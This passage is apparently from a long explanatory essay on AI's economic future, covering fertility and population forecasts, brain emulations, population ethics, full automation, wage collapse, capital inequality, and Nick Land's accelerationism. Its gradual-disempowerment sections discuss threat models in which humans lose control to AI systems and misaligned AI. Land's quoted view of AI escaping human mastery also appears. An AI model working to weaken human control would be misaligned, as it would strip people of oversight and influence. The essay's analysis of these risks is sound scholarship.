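But births won't hold steady if women have 1.6 children each. At that rate, each generation would be about 78 percent as large as the one before. If women had 4 billion babies over the next 30 years, all future births would total about 18 billion. Even if nobody ever died again, adding the people now alive would give roughly 26 billion, about half of Andreessen's figure. Longer lives could make up the difference only if people who lived for centuries also chose to have larger families.

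### Whether wealth raises births

Andreessen expects AI to make people much richer, so the prediction could still come true if richer people have more children. But some of the poorest countries have the highest fertility rates. Singapore's fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade, and its government has committed nearly S$7 billion ($5.5 billion) to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026. Aris treats Singapore as a test of every theory that people would have more children if they could afford them, but it is a poor test because Singapore differs from other places in housing, schooling and working hours as well as wealth.

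Lotteries provide better evidence, because chance decides who gets the money. In *Fortunate Families?*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026) compared Swedish lottery players who had the same chances but won prizes of different sizes. For each million kronor they won (about $140,000), players had 0.033 more children over the next ten years. Men had 0.056 more, an increase of nearly 14 percent. The estimate for women was positive but not statistically significant, though the data are too imprecise to show that the effect differs between the sexes. Unmarried men were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to marry within five years, and the economists estimate that more years of marriage explain 20 to 40 percent of the extra children men had. Combining their results with those of other lottery studies, they again found that unearned wealth raises fertility.

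The effect is real but small. If it stays proportional and later births don't add to it, a winner would need about fifteen such prizes, or $2.1 million, to have the extra half a child that separates a fertility rate of 1.6 from one of 2.1. A lottery prize also makes one man richer than his rivals for a partner, whereas growth from AI that everyone shared would not. And if AI makes people richer by raising their wages, each hour they spend with a child will cost them more in lost pay.

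*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango 2026) includes this trade-off in a model of how AI affects families. Parents spend a fixed share of their time on each child, so a higher wage makes children easier to afford but also increases the income parents give up to care for them. In the model, better AI makes workers more productive, and the extra income raises fertility modestly. If AI substitutes closely enough for workers, wages fall and so does fertility. Yango considers this case implausible on present estimates, but it is the relevant one for visions in which machines do nearly all the work.

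AI could also give people more time, and some evidence suggests that time affects how many children they plan to have. *Work from Home and Fertility* (Davis, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026) asked American women aged 20 to 39 how a lasting change in their ability to work from home would affect their plans. Gaining the option raised the number of children they planned by 0.15 on average, and losing it lowered the number by 0.10. The effect could be larger if automation freed parents from work altogether and household robots did the laundry. But adding 0.15 to the American fertility rate of about 1.6 would still leave it well below replacement.

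Other technology has probably lowered births. *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026) compares places with better and worse AT&T coverage from 2007 to 2011, when only AT&T customers in the United States could use an iPhone. It attributes between 33 and 52 percent of the fall in the American fertility rate to the phone's spread, and survey data suggest that people met in person less and had sex less often. That is a large effect for one device, and other researchers will need to check it. The Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank that promotes marriage, expects AI companions to reduce births in a similar way.

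Economists have no standard explanation for the worldwide decline in fertility. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a statistical model to 236 countries and territories and found a separate downward trend in 219 of them, with none levelling off. The steepest falls are now among poorer and less educated women in low- and middle-income countries. In their abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) reproduces, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap. The change can be modest. If half of all women have one child fewer, the average drops from 1.8 to 1.3. The two researchers add that "nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1". The Marginal Revolution post gives more weight to birth control, which reached many women only slowly.

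Some people don't want children, and money can't change that. In *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, Thompson cites a survey in which the share of young Chinese women with no desire for children rose from about 5 percent in 2012 to 47 percent in 2023. AI might make people want children more or less, but the available evidence suggests that extra money and time would raise births only slightly, if at all. Andreessen's figure requires nearly double the present American rate for more than a century.

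### People as the source of ideas

Techno-optimists also have an economic reason to want more people, which the American economist Julian Simon gave in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). He accepted that a growing population causes shortages at first, but argued that the resulting higher prices lead people to look for new supplies, substitutes and better methods. The new methods remain after the shortage has passed, so people usually end up better off than if it had never happened. Simon concluded that human ingenuity is the most important resource, and that a larger population has more of it.

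In 1980 Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected overpopulation to cause famine, that five metals would be cheaper in ten years, after adjusting for inflation. The world's population grew by about 800 million, all five prices fell, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576.07. Simon would have lost the same bet in many other decades of the twentieth century, so it is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. His argument also assumes that people are able to look for solutions to problems, but a population of poor farmers without schools may grow quickly and invent little.

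The Stanford economist Charles Jones has put a related idea into a mathematical model. Everybody can use the same design for a solar panel, whereas a meal feeds only one person, so living standards depend on the total number of ideas. Since people produce ideas, Jones concluded in a talk titled *AI and Economic Growth* that long-run income per person depends on the number of people looking for them.

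A simple version of the model is g = R / A^β, where g is the growth rate of the stock of ideas, R is the number of researchers, A is the stock of ideas, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock grows. If the number of researchers stays constant, growth slows as A rises. Steady growth requires more researchers every year, and ideas then grow at the growth rate of R divided by β. If β is 3, close to estimates for the American economy, the number of researchers has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep ideas growing by 1 percent.

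In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) asked what happens when the population shrinks instead. Suppose the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent a year today, researchers are a fixed share of the population, and the population falls by 1 percent a year, roughly what 1.6 children per woman implies. With β at 3, the stock of ideas can never rise by more than about 59 percent, so living standards level off while the population heads towards zero. If fertility is slightly above replacement, both income and population grow without limit. Jones also found that a society that acts too late can get stuck on the path of decline.

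AI could break the link between population and growth. If AI systems can do research, R includes them as well as people. In the same example, if the number of AI researchers grew by 30 percent a year, ideas would eventually grow by 10 percent a year, even if the human population halved. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review, calls this kind of AI an "accumulable substitute for human labor", meaning that an economy can use its output to build more of it, which it can't do with people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a decade of rapidly growing AI research could produce technological progress that would take more than 300 years at the normal rate.

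AI systems that do research would keep growth going as the population shrinks, but they would also largely remove the economic reason to want more people. In the model without AI, each additional researcher helps everyone a little, which gives a government a good reason to support families. Suppose a million human researchers work alongside AI systems that do as much as 99 million more. Doubling the number of human researchers would then raise the total research effort by only 1 percent, instead of doubling it as it would without AI.

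People would still matter to growth if AI could not do some steps in research, but they would matter less as AI did more. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such steps "weak links". A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, and that slower step limits the whole project. Princeton (2026) summarises a model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which workers' share of income goes to zero under full automation, while growth slows in the long run if people permanently keep some tasks. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Tom Davidson and colleagues find that growth could still become explosive despite such bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

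Recent history also gives reason to doubt that growth needs a rising population, at least over decades. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) found that countries and regions with lower birth rates produced more patents for labour-saving technology and had faster productivity growth. They argue that firms respond to a shortage of young workers by inventing ways to do without them. This doesn't refute Jones's long-run result, because a country with few children can use ideas from elsewhere, but the whole world cannot. It suggests, though, that a shrinking workforce can speed up automation and so further reduce the need for people.

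### If the new people are digital

A vast population becomes far more plausible if the new people are digital. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes a world of "ems", or brain emulations. Engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail, model how each kind of cell works, and run the model on a computer. A sufficiently accurate model would think, talk and work like the person who was scanned.

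A human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, but copying an em with all its skills takes minutes. Suppose running one em costs $1 an hour and its work earns $20. Each extra copy makes the firm $19 an hour, so firms keep copying until the extra supply drives the pay down close to $1. Hanson therefore expects wages near subsistence, which for an em means the cost of computer hardware, energy and cooling. He thinks the economy might double every month or so. At that pace, a million ems would pass 50 billion in sixteen months, while families of three children would take about 150 years.

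In Hanson's forecast, most ems are copies of a few hundred of the most productive humans. They work for most of their waking hours, typically at about a thousand times human speed. A busy em may make a copy to do a few hours' work, then end the copy or retire it to a slower speed. Hanson doesn't think their lives would be miserable. Their virtual homes could be beautiful at almost no cost, hunger and disease wouldn't exist, and employers would copy people who enjoyed the work. A hedonist might approve of such lives, but an em that runs only while its work pays has very little control over its life, so it would count as badly off under the capability approach even if it were cheerful.

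Biological humans could no longer earn a living by working in Hanson's world. They would start out owning almost everything, so those with stocks or land could become very rich as the economy grew, even as their share of it shrank. Hanson compares them to retirees, whose savings younger workers mostly leave alone. Anyone without property, insurance or charity could starve. Hanson expects the era to last only one or two calendar years, which might feel like thousands of years to the ems, and he doesn't claim to know what would follow.

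The usual objection to the forecast is that AI has developed differently. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how each cell behaves. Meanwhile, companies have built capable AI systems without copying any brain. Hanson's argument about copying and wages applies to those systems too, but his claim about population is harder to apply to them. A copy of a human brain would have a strong case for being a person, but a program trained on text might have no experiences at all, in which case copying it would add workers without adding people.

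In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued that if some digital minds had wellbeing, they could be "super-beneficiaries", which get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. A digital mind might cost much less to keep than a person. It might run thousands of times faster, and so live through centuries in a year. Its designers might make its pleasures stronger or its wants easier to satisfy. It could also multiply as fast as someone supplied the hardware.

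Shulman and Bostrom saw that these traits would strain moral rules that work among humans. If every mind has one vote, a mind could win an election by copying itself a million times the night before. The money for a guaranteed income for every mind would soon run out if the number of minds could double every hour. If the goal is to maximize total wellbeing, the best use of nearly every resource would be to give it to the super-beneficiaries and leave humans with nothing.

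"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" suggests that a compromise might require surprisingly little sacrifice. If digital minds received 99.99 percent of all resources and humans received 0.01 percent, someone who counts total wellbeing would consider the result almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. If humanity had expanded into space by then, the humans' tiny share might still make them far richer than anyone today. The proposal works only if whoever holds power keeps to it, and nobody has shown how humans could enforce it against minds that outnumbered and outthought them.

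A trillion ems would not increase the number of humans, but they wouldn't have to replace humans either, since the two could coexist.

### Whether more people would be better

Even if AI produced 50 billion people or a trillion ems, it is unclear that the world would be better for it. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that a few plausible steps lead from a small, happy population to a huge one whose members barely have lives worth living. He called the result the repugnant conclusion. One route to it runs as follows:

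1. Begin with 10 billion people, each with a lifetime wellbeing of 80. The total is 800 billion.
2. Add 10 billion other people at 40. Their lives are good, and nobody else is affected, so it is hard to see how the addition makes things worse. The total is 1,200 billion.
3. Even out the two groups and raise the average slightly, so that all 20 billion people have 65. The total is 1,300 billion, and there is no more inequality. This seems better than the second step.

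The third population therefore seems no worse than the first, though its members are worse off than the original 10 billion. Repeating the steps leads to the conclusion that an enormous population at a wellbeing of 1 also seems no worse than the first, and each stage looks as reasonable as the one before. Anyone who ranks populations by total wellbeing reaches this conclusion without the steps.

Philosophers have tried to block the argument in several ways. One is to judge populations by their average wellbeing, but then adding people with excellent lives makes the world worse whenever everyone else is slightly happier. Another is to set a critical level, such as 20, and subtract it from each person's wellbeing. A life at 1 then counts as minus 19, which blocks the repugnant conclusion. But creating enough lives at 1 would be worse than creating a few lives of torment, which seems at least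 as bad as the repugnant conclusion. Others, including Torbjörn Tännsjö, accept the conclusion and think our intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable. In 2021, a group of 29 philosophers and economists agreed that a theory of population could be adequate even if it implied the repugnant conclusion.

Hanson's crowded world of low-paid ems isn't necessarily an example of the repugnant conclusion, because an em's wages don't determine how good its life is. If virtual comforts are cheap, an em on a subsistence wage might have a wellbeing of 60. Super-beneficiaries avoid the repugnant conclusion more clearly, since they could be both more numerous than humans and happier. For someone who counts total wellbeing, a large population of them wouldn't be repugnant, but it would be harder to justify keeping any resources for human beings.

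People who hold the person-affecting view reject an earlier step in the argument. As Jan Narveson put it in 1973, we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On this view, the 40 billion or so extra people in Andreessen's future wouldn't by themselves make the world better. But nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to create a child who would live in constant agony, and it is hard to explain why that child's misery is a reason not to create it if a happy child's joy is no reason to create one.

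Someone who holds the person-affecting view can still favour a larger population if it benefits people who will exist anyway. People who want children would benefit if AI gave them the time and money to have them. Simon and Jones describe a broader benefit, which is that each new person may have ideas that everyone can use, but AI systems that do research could provide that benefit without any births.

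## Full automation with people as owners

Andreessen expects people to keep paid work however good machines become. The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate every job, expect wages to collapse but think most people will be much better off. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil started the company in 2025 after working at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where AI companies can train their models, so its founders have a commercial interest in the future they recommend.

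Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that someone will build machines to replace workers whatever anyone else decides. They give the example of cleaning a room. A vacuum cleaner helps a person work faster, but somebody still has to push it. A humanoid robot can clean alone, and a factory can make a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms. They think nearly every job is like this, so in the long run machines that replace people will outcompete tools that assist them. They also think people should welcome this, because automated research could cure diseases and lengthen billions of lives.

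### How people would live without wages

In *Life after work*, a second essay from 2025, the three founders point out that people live on dividends, rent, pensions and government payments as well as wages. Wages track living standards today because most people get most of their income from work, and full automation would break that connection.

Their historical example is child labour. Farm families once put children to work from the age of five because they couldn't manage otherwise. Machines made families richer, parents sent their children to school, and governments outlawed most child labour. The founders expect adults to stop working in much the same way. The example supports their claim that a rich society can afford to keep people who don't earn. But when children stopped earning, they had parents who still earned wages and, in most cases, loved them. After full automation, adults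 would depend on the value of their investments and on governments.

The founders compare a fully automated economy to Qatar's. Migrants make up about 94 percent of Qatar's workforce, but most welfare benefits go only to citizens, who have minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. In the automated economy, thousands of robots might work for each human. Barnett and his co-founders call a tenfold rise in output a very conservative estimate. They calculate that if American tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay adults more than $150,000 a year on average.

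The sum is affordable on those assumptions. The United States has about 270 million adults, so the payments would cost around $40 trillion a year, or 13 percent of an economy that had grown from $30 trillion to $300 trillion. But federal revenue wouldn't automatically rise tenfold with the economy. Payroll taxes bring in about a third of it, and income tax on wages brings in much of the rest. If wages collapsed, Congress would have to raise most of the money from profits, dividends, land or the machines themselves.

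Qatar also shows how much the distribution of wealth depends on the government. Its wealth comes mainly from natural gas, which the state controls, and its citizens have no elected parliament that could insist on a share. Norway spread its oil money widely, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil. In Equatorial Guinea, an oil boom enriched the ruling family while most people stayed poor.

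### Why wages can fall while output soars

When an AI is a perfect substitute for a worker, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than the AI's hourly cost. In the earlier example of the $5 robot, someone who works half as fast as the robot can earn at most $2.50 an hour. This limit falls whenever chips, robots or electricity become cheaper.

In a hypothetical economy that produces 100 units of output a year, workers receive 60 percent. Full automation raises output tenfold and cuts labour's share to 5 percent.

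| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 5% |
| Total wages | 60 | 50 |
| Capital income | 40 | 950 |
| A 10% levy on capital income | 4 | 95 |

Total wages fall by a sixth, so without the levy a typical worker who owns nothing becomes poorer even though the economy is ten times as rich. The levy would bring in 95, more than everyone used to earn from work, and owners would still keep 855, up from 40. The economy produces enough for everyone, so living standards depend on who owns the machines and who can decide to tax the owners.

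Barnett thinks that wages could eventually fall much further than this. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from a standard formula for output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

Here L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, A is the level of technology, and a and b are fractions that measure how much labour and capital contribute to output. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Because a is less than 1, the wage falls as labour grows. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, and AI increases the supply of labour tenfold with everything else unchanged, the wage drops to about 40 percent of its old level.

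If capital also grows tenfold, the wage recovers completely. Barnett thinks AI could grow faster than other capital at first, since the world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. But AI could also help build railways and improve technology, which would raise A. He therefore thinks wages could plausibly hold up or even rise for many years after AGI arrives.

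Barnett's long-run pessimism comes from land and energy, which investment can't increase without limit. Suppose labour contributes 60 percent of output, capital 30 percent and land 10 percent. If labour and capital both grow a hundredfold on the same land, the wage falls to about 63 percent of its old level, and technology has to improve by almost 60 percent to restore it. He argues that technology can't keep improving at a steady rate forever. At 1 percent a year, productivity would grow by a factor of about 10^129 in 30,000 years, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

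If wages stay below what human workers need to survive, workers starve, labour becomes scarce and wages recover. An AI worker needs only energy and hardware, so it could keep working for pay too low to keep a person alive. The owners of AI could also outbid people for the land that grows food. Crops typically store about 1 percent of the sunlight that reaches them, while solar panels turn about 20 percent into electricity, so a landowner might earn more by powering a data centre than by growing wheat.

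Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages crashing below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He adds that this forecast is only about wages, and that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

### Comparative advantage and the price of computing

The best-known argument on the other side is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, in which the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues that people could have good jobs even if AI did everything better. Like Andreessen, Smith relies on comparative advantage, but he also explains what might keep AI scarce enough for the principle to help workers.

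He imagines that a unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same unit could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, so using it to see a patient would lose $1,000 of value. The AI therefore does the engineering, and the human doctor sees the patient. As society gets richer, people may pay her more and more.

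Barnett accepts the principle but denies that it guarantees a living wage. Both men's reasoning implies that an employer will pay a person no more than it would cost to use AI instead, and that cost includes what the AI could earn elsewhere. They disagree about whether AI will stay expensive.

Smith thinks computing power would stay expensive no matter how much of it there was, because a richer society finds more valuable uses for every unit. That would follow if the supply were fixed. Suppose, though, that a company can add another unit for $10. It will keep adding units until the least valuable use is worth only $10, and companies can build more if demand rises. The human doctor then competes with an AI appointment that costs $10. Since an hour of her work is worth a fifth as much as that appointment, she can charge at most $2 for it.

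Smith answers that computing power is hard to make. He cites Rock's law, the rule that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. This is weak support, because newer factories have also produced far more computing power per dollar. Still, a lasting shortage of chips would protect wages, since people can live without chips. A shortage of energy or land would hurt them, because people need both. Smith compares this danger to late nineteenth-century India, where growing cash crops for distant buyers probably worsened a famine that killed millions.

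He reposted the essay in 2026 with an introduction that stresses these conditions. His optimism about good jobs and wages depends on limits that apply to AI but not to people. These limits could be physical or imposed by government, and he favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy and land.

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith's original post, argues that the principle rests on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is strong enough. Textbook examples usually leave out the cost of dealing with a trading partner, which could be large. To employ a person, a factory that runs at machine speed might have to slow down, heat its halls and check for mistakes. If that costs more than her work is worth, employing her would lose money even if she worked for free.

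### Horses after 1915

Horses also had a comparative advantage, in pulling things. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Smith explains that horses took up urban land and people's time, and that both became more valuable in other uses once motor vehicles arrived. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that people still keep some horses for entertainment, as they might still pay for human athletes and companions. But no economic law guarantees that everyone who wants such a job will get one, or that it will pay well.

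The comparison with horses shows that an economy can grow while a once essential kind of work loses nearly all its value, but it is a poor guide to what would happen to the workers. Horses owned nothing, and their owners decided how many to breed and when to slaughter them. Even if retraining no longer helped, people could still own the machines and vote.

### How unequal the owners would be

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), economist Philip Trammell and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has invested in Mechanize, expect ownership to become extremely unequal. Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated hammers, the return on each one fell and the workers who used them became more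 valuable. Full automation would remove this correction, because a robot needs no worker to operate it.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American income before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same return, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. But the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house in Kansas City contributes nothing to an automated economy. Company shares would gain much more, and the Gini coefficient for share ownership is above 0.9. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for income might reach 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

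Inequality could then keep growing. If two equal fortunes grow by 10 percent and 8 percent a year, the first will be two and a half times as large as the second after 50 years and more than six times as large after 100. Rich investors can already buy into young private companies that ordinary savers can't. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Poor countries would suffer too, since they have mostly caught up by putting cheap labour to better use.

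Barnett and his co-founders could accept much of this and still be right that most people would prosper, because a tiny share of an enormous economy may be enough. Suppose a retired cleaner has $20,000 in an index fund that pays her $800 a year. If her income rose as fast as capital income does in the table, she would receive $19,000 a year. That estimate is too high, because whoever financed the new machines would own much of the new capital. Growth in capital income would also do nothing for the quarter of Americans who have no wealth or are in debt.

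Trammell and Patel think that a global, highly progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a reply in the economics newsletter Economic Forces, separates this proposal from the prediction that labour's share of income will fall to zero. It lists several questions that the debate tends to mix up, including how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. The first could matter considerably, because if robots last only three years, their owners must use much of their income to replace them and have less left to spend or pay in tax than capital's share of income suggests.

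### Whether governments would share the wealth

Barnett and colleagues expect democracies to redistribute enough without a newly designed system for doing so. In developed countries, social spending has grown from less than 10 percent of national output in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent. They argue that the rich would have abolished progressive taxes long ago if they could, so the rich must have less political power than people think. They also cite research finding that campaign spending has little effect on how people vote.

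This is real evidence about the twentieth century, but governments then needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. *AI & Jobs*, an essay on political leverage after automation, describes a "thin veneer" view, on which groups won their rights because they could strike or revolt. If this view is correct, those rights could erode once nobody needs human labour and autonomous weapons make revolts hopeless. On the more hopeful view, courts, constitutions and a widespread belief in equality can protect people who lack that leverage. Pensioners give this view some support, since they are well protected in many countries although few of them work. But they also vote in large numbers and have children who work.

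Competition between countries is a further problem for the founders. They argue that no nation can reject AI because its rivals would soon overtake it, but the same competition would also discourage generous pensions. Suppose two fully automated countries have economies of equal size. One reinvests half its output and grows by 20 percent a year. The other reinvests only 40 percent so that it can spend an extra tenth of its output on its citizens, and it grows by 16 percent a year. After twenty years the first economy is almost twice as large. If the two are military rivals, the second government will have a strong reason to cut payments to its citizens.

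### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that if such pressures continued, people could lose control of their future without any AI trying to seize it. Economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to function, and AI would weaken that dependence.

Firms that replaced workers would undercut firms that didn't. The same competition would then give firms a reason to replace managers and investors, so people would lose both their wages and their say over what the economy produces. Production would shift to serve the remaining buyers, including other automated firms.

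Culture has also had to keep people alive and productive. A sect that told its members to starve would soon have no members left to spread its teaching. If AI systems produced most of the news, songs and private conversation, a harmful idea could spread even if the people who believed it were too unhealthy to pass it on. AI could also exploit people's psychological weaknesses more effectively than human advertisers do.

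A state that raised its revenue from AI companies and used AI for administration and policing would have less reason to look after its citizens. It might run efficiently but leave citizens no effective way to influence it.

Losses in one area would speed up losses in the others. Suppose a few AI companies pay most of a country's taxes. The government depends on them, so it relaxes its rules on replacing workers. More people lose their incomes and can no longer support parties, newspapers and lawsuits. Meanwhile, daily conversations with AI systems make people comfortable with machine government, and they vote to hand over more decisions. Each step might be legal and even popular. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and end in human extinction, since people need land and energy that others would want to use. They also concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan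 to stop it.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the argument that people could slowly lose control to AI, accepts that most people might lose power but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, governments can tax them. AI may supply most culture, but people with money will still decide what to pay for. People whom AI exploits will do visibly badly, so others will avoid copying them. The reply also asks how a few dozen political leaders and company heads could fail to notice that they were losing control if they had honest and extremely capable AI advisers.

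Its author thinks this could happen if AI were misaligned, meaning it didn't reliably pursue what its users or developers wanted. The author guesses that if researchers had solved that problem, the disempowerment of all humans would be about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The author adds that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI might be wise, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

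Defenders of the original argument reply that ownership can become ceremonial. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. This example supports them less than it seems to, because English kings resisted losing their power. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and his son James II lost the throne in a revolution. People who stand to lose everything may resist too.

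A better reply is that people would be less secure if they lived only on what they own. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work and rebuild them. After full automation she would have no wage to fall back on, so a single theft, bad law or failed investment could ruin her permanently. Culture is also harder to control through spending than the critic suggests, because it shapes what people want to buy.

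The critic's point about elites is persuasive, but most people would lose their influence whether power went to a few dozen people or to institutions that nobody controlled. The distinction matters more for survival, since a small human elite would at least keep itself alive and might keep others alive too.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different problem. The argument depends on institutions serving people well enough today to notice and correct mistakes. If they already serve people badly, people have less to lose, but also less reason to expect the institutions to correct themselves in time.

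### Whether people could choose otherwise

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios describe society sliding into disaster with almost no opposition. He notes that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each loss worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. Unemployed workers might organise, voters might elect parties that ban some uses of AI, and people might refuse to deal with machines. The expectation of full automation could also cause a political crisis before the technology exists, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail because customers rush to withdraw their money.

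This objection applies more strongly to Mechanize. Its founders compare humanity to a stream that runs into a valley and can be delayed but not diverted. They point to inventions that people made independently at about the same time. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult each discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They also note that the Aztecs and the Spanish developed irrigation, money and standing armies without contact with each other.

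These cases are good evidence that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, but much weaker evidence about how people use them. Bell's telephone became a private monopoly in the United States, while in much of Europe the state ran the network. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that countries have restricted nuclear power and human cloning, but argue that nuclear power had good substitutes and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They may be right that a technology with large and immediate benefits is harder to stop.

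Jan Kulveit says Mechanize's essay leaves out the possibility that humanity could become better at acting together. Kulveit admits that humanity isn't very coordinated today but thinks it is becoming more so. Luke Drago, who co-founded the start-up Workshop Labs, argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can choose to develop some technologies before others even if they can't stop progress altogether.

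The founders' two essays are also in tension. In one, they argue that competition leaves people almost no control over technology. In the other, they rely on voters to tax the owners of that technology against the owners' interests. Both claims could be true if economic forces determined what people build but left politics to decide who benefits. But a government that can impose heavy taxes on AI companies can probably also influence how fast those companies replace workers.

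### The labour market in 2026

So far the evidence concerns only the possible beginnings of such a change. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University use payroll records to follow American workers in jobs that AI might affect, such as programming and customer service. In August 2026 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. In the first version of the study, in 2025, they had found a relative decline of 13 percent. They don't claim that AI has put large numbers of people out of work, and the title of the 2026 update begins "No Widespread Displacement".

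A gap like this doesn't measure how many jobs AI has destroyed. It would be 19 percent, for example, if employment in exposed jobs stayed at 100 while employment in other jobs rose from 100 to 123. Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. The Stanford researchers allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, but a firm may have reasons unrelated to AI to stop hiring young programmers while still hiring other staff.

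Results from elsewhere have been less dramatic. In 2025 Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined official Danish records with surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, and found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of them. Their data stop in 2024, before AI could do long tasks with little supervision.

None of this can settle the disagreement between Barnett and Smith, because both expect AI to take over many existing tasks. They disagree about what people could earn once AI can do all of them. Falling pay across all ages and occupations would be evidence against Smith's view. Rising pay wouldn't refute Barnett, who thinks wages may keep rising for years after employers widely adopt AGI.

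## Effective accelerationism and the growth of intelligence as the goal

Mechanize's founders defend full automation because they expect it to make people richer and healthier. Nick Land, who gave accelerationism its most extreme form in the 1990s, did not aim to benefit people. He argued that capitalism is an emerging artificial intelligence with no reason to preserve them. E/acc's founders borrowed his view of capitalism as a form of intelligence, combined it with a theory from physics, and concluded that people should help this intelligence grow.

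### Land's argument about capitalism

Land presented "Meltdown" as a talk at the University of Warwick in the spring of 1994. RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) describes an audience of academics, artists, hackers and DJs, most of them tired from a rave the night before. "Meltdown" tells the history of capitalism as science fiction, full of viruses, drugs and escaped AIs. In 2017, Land gave a plainer version in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, starting from the idea of feedback.

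A thermostat uses negative feedback to keep a room's temperature steady, turning the heating off when the room gets too warm. Positive feedback makes a change larger, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Land thinks commerce and industry amplify each other this way, because profits pay for machines and machines bring in more profit. He writes of this process: "It grows in order to grow. Mankind is its temporary host, not its master."

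Competition could stop people from controlling such a process, because investors who spend their earnings fall behind those who reinvest them. Land similarly writes in *Meltdown* that investors benefit only by maximising profit, which pushes aside unproductive consumption.

The same pressure leads firms to replace workers with machines, and markets reward whoever solves a problem more cheaply. Land concludes that markets learn to manufacture intelligence. In his view, capital keeps its human features only while it is underdeveloped, and man is "a problem, drag". In "Machinic Desire" (1993), which d'Ancona quotes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, Land describes the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that must build itself from its enemy's resources. He predicts in "Meltdown" that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

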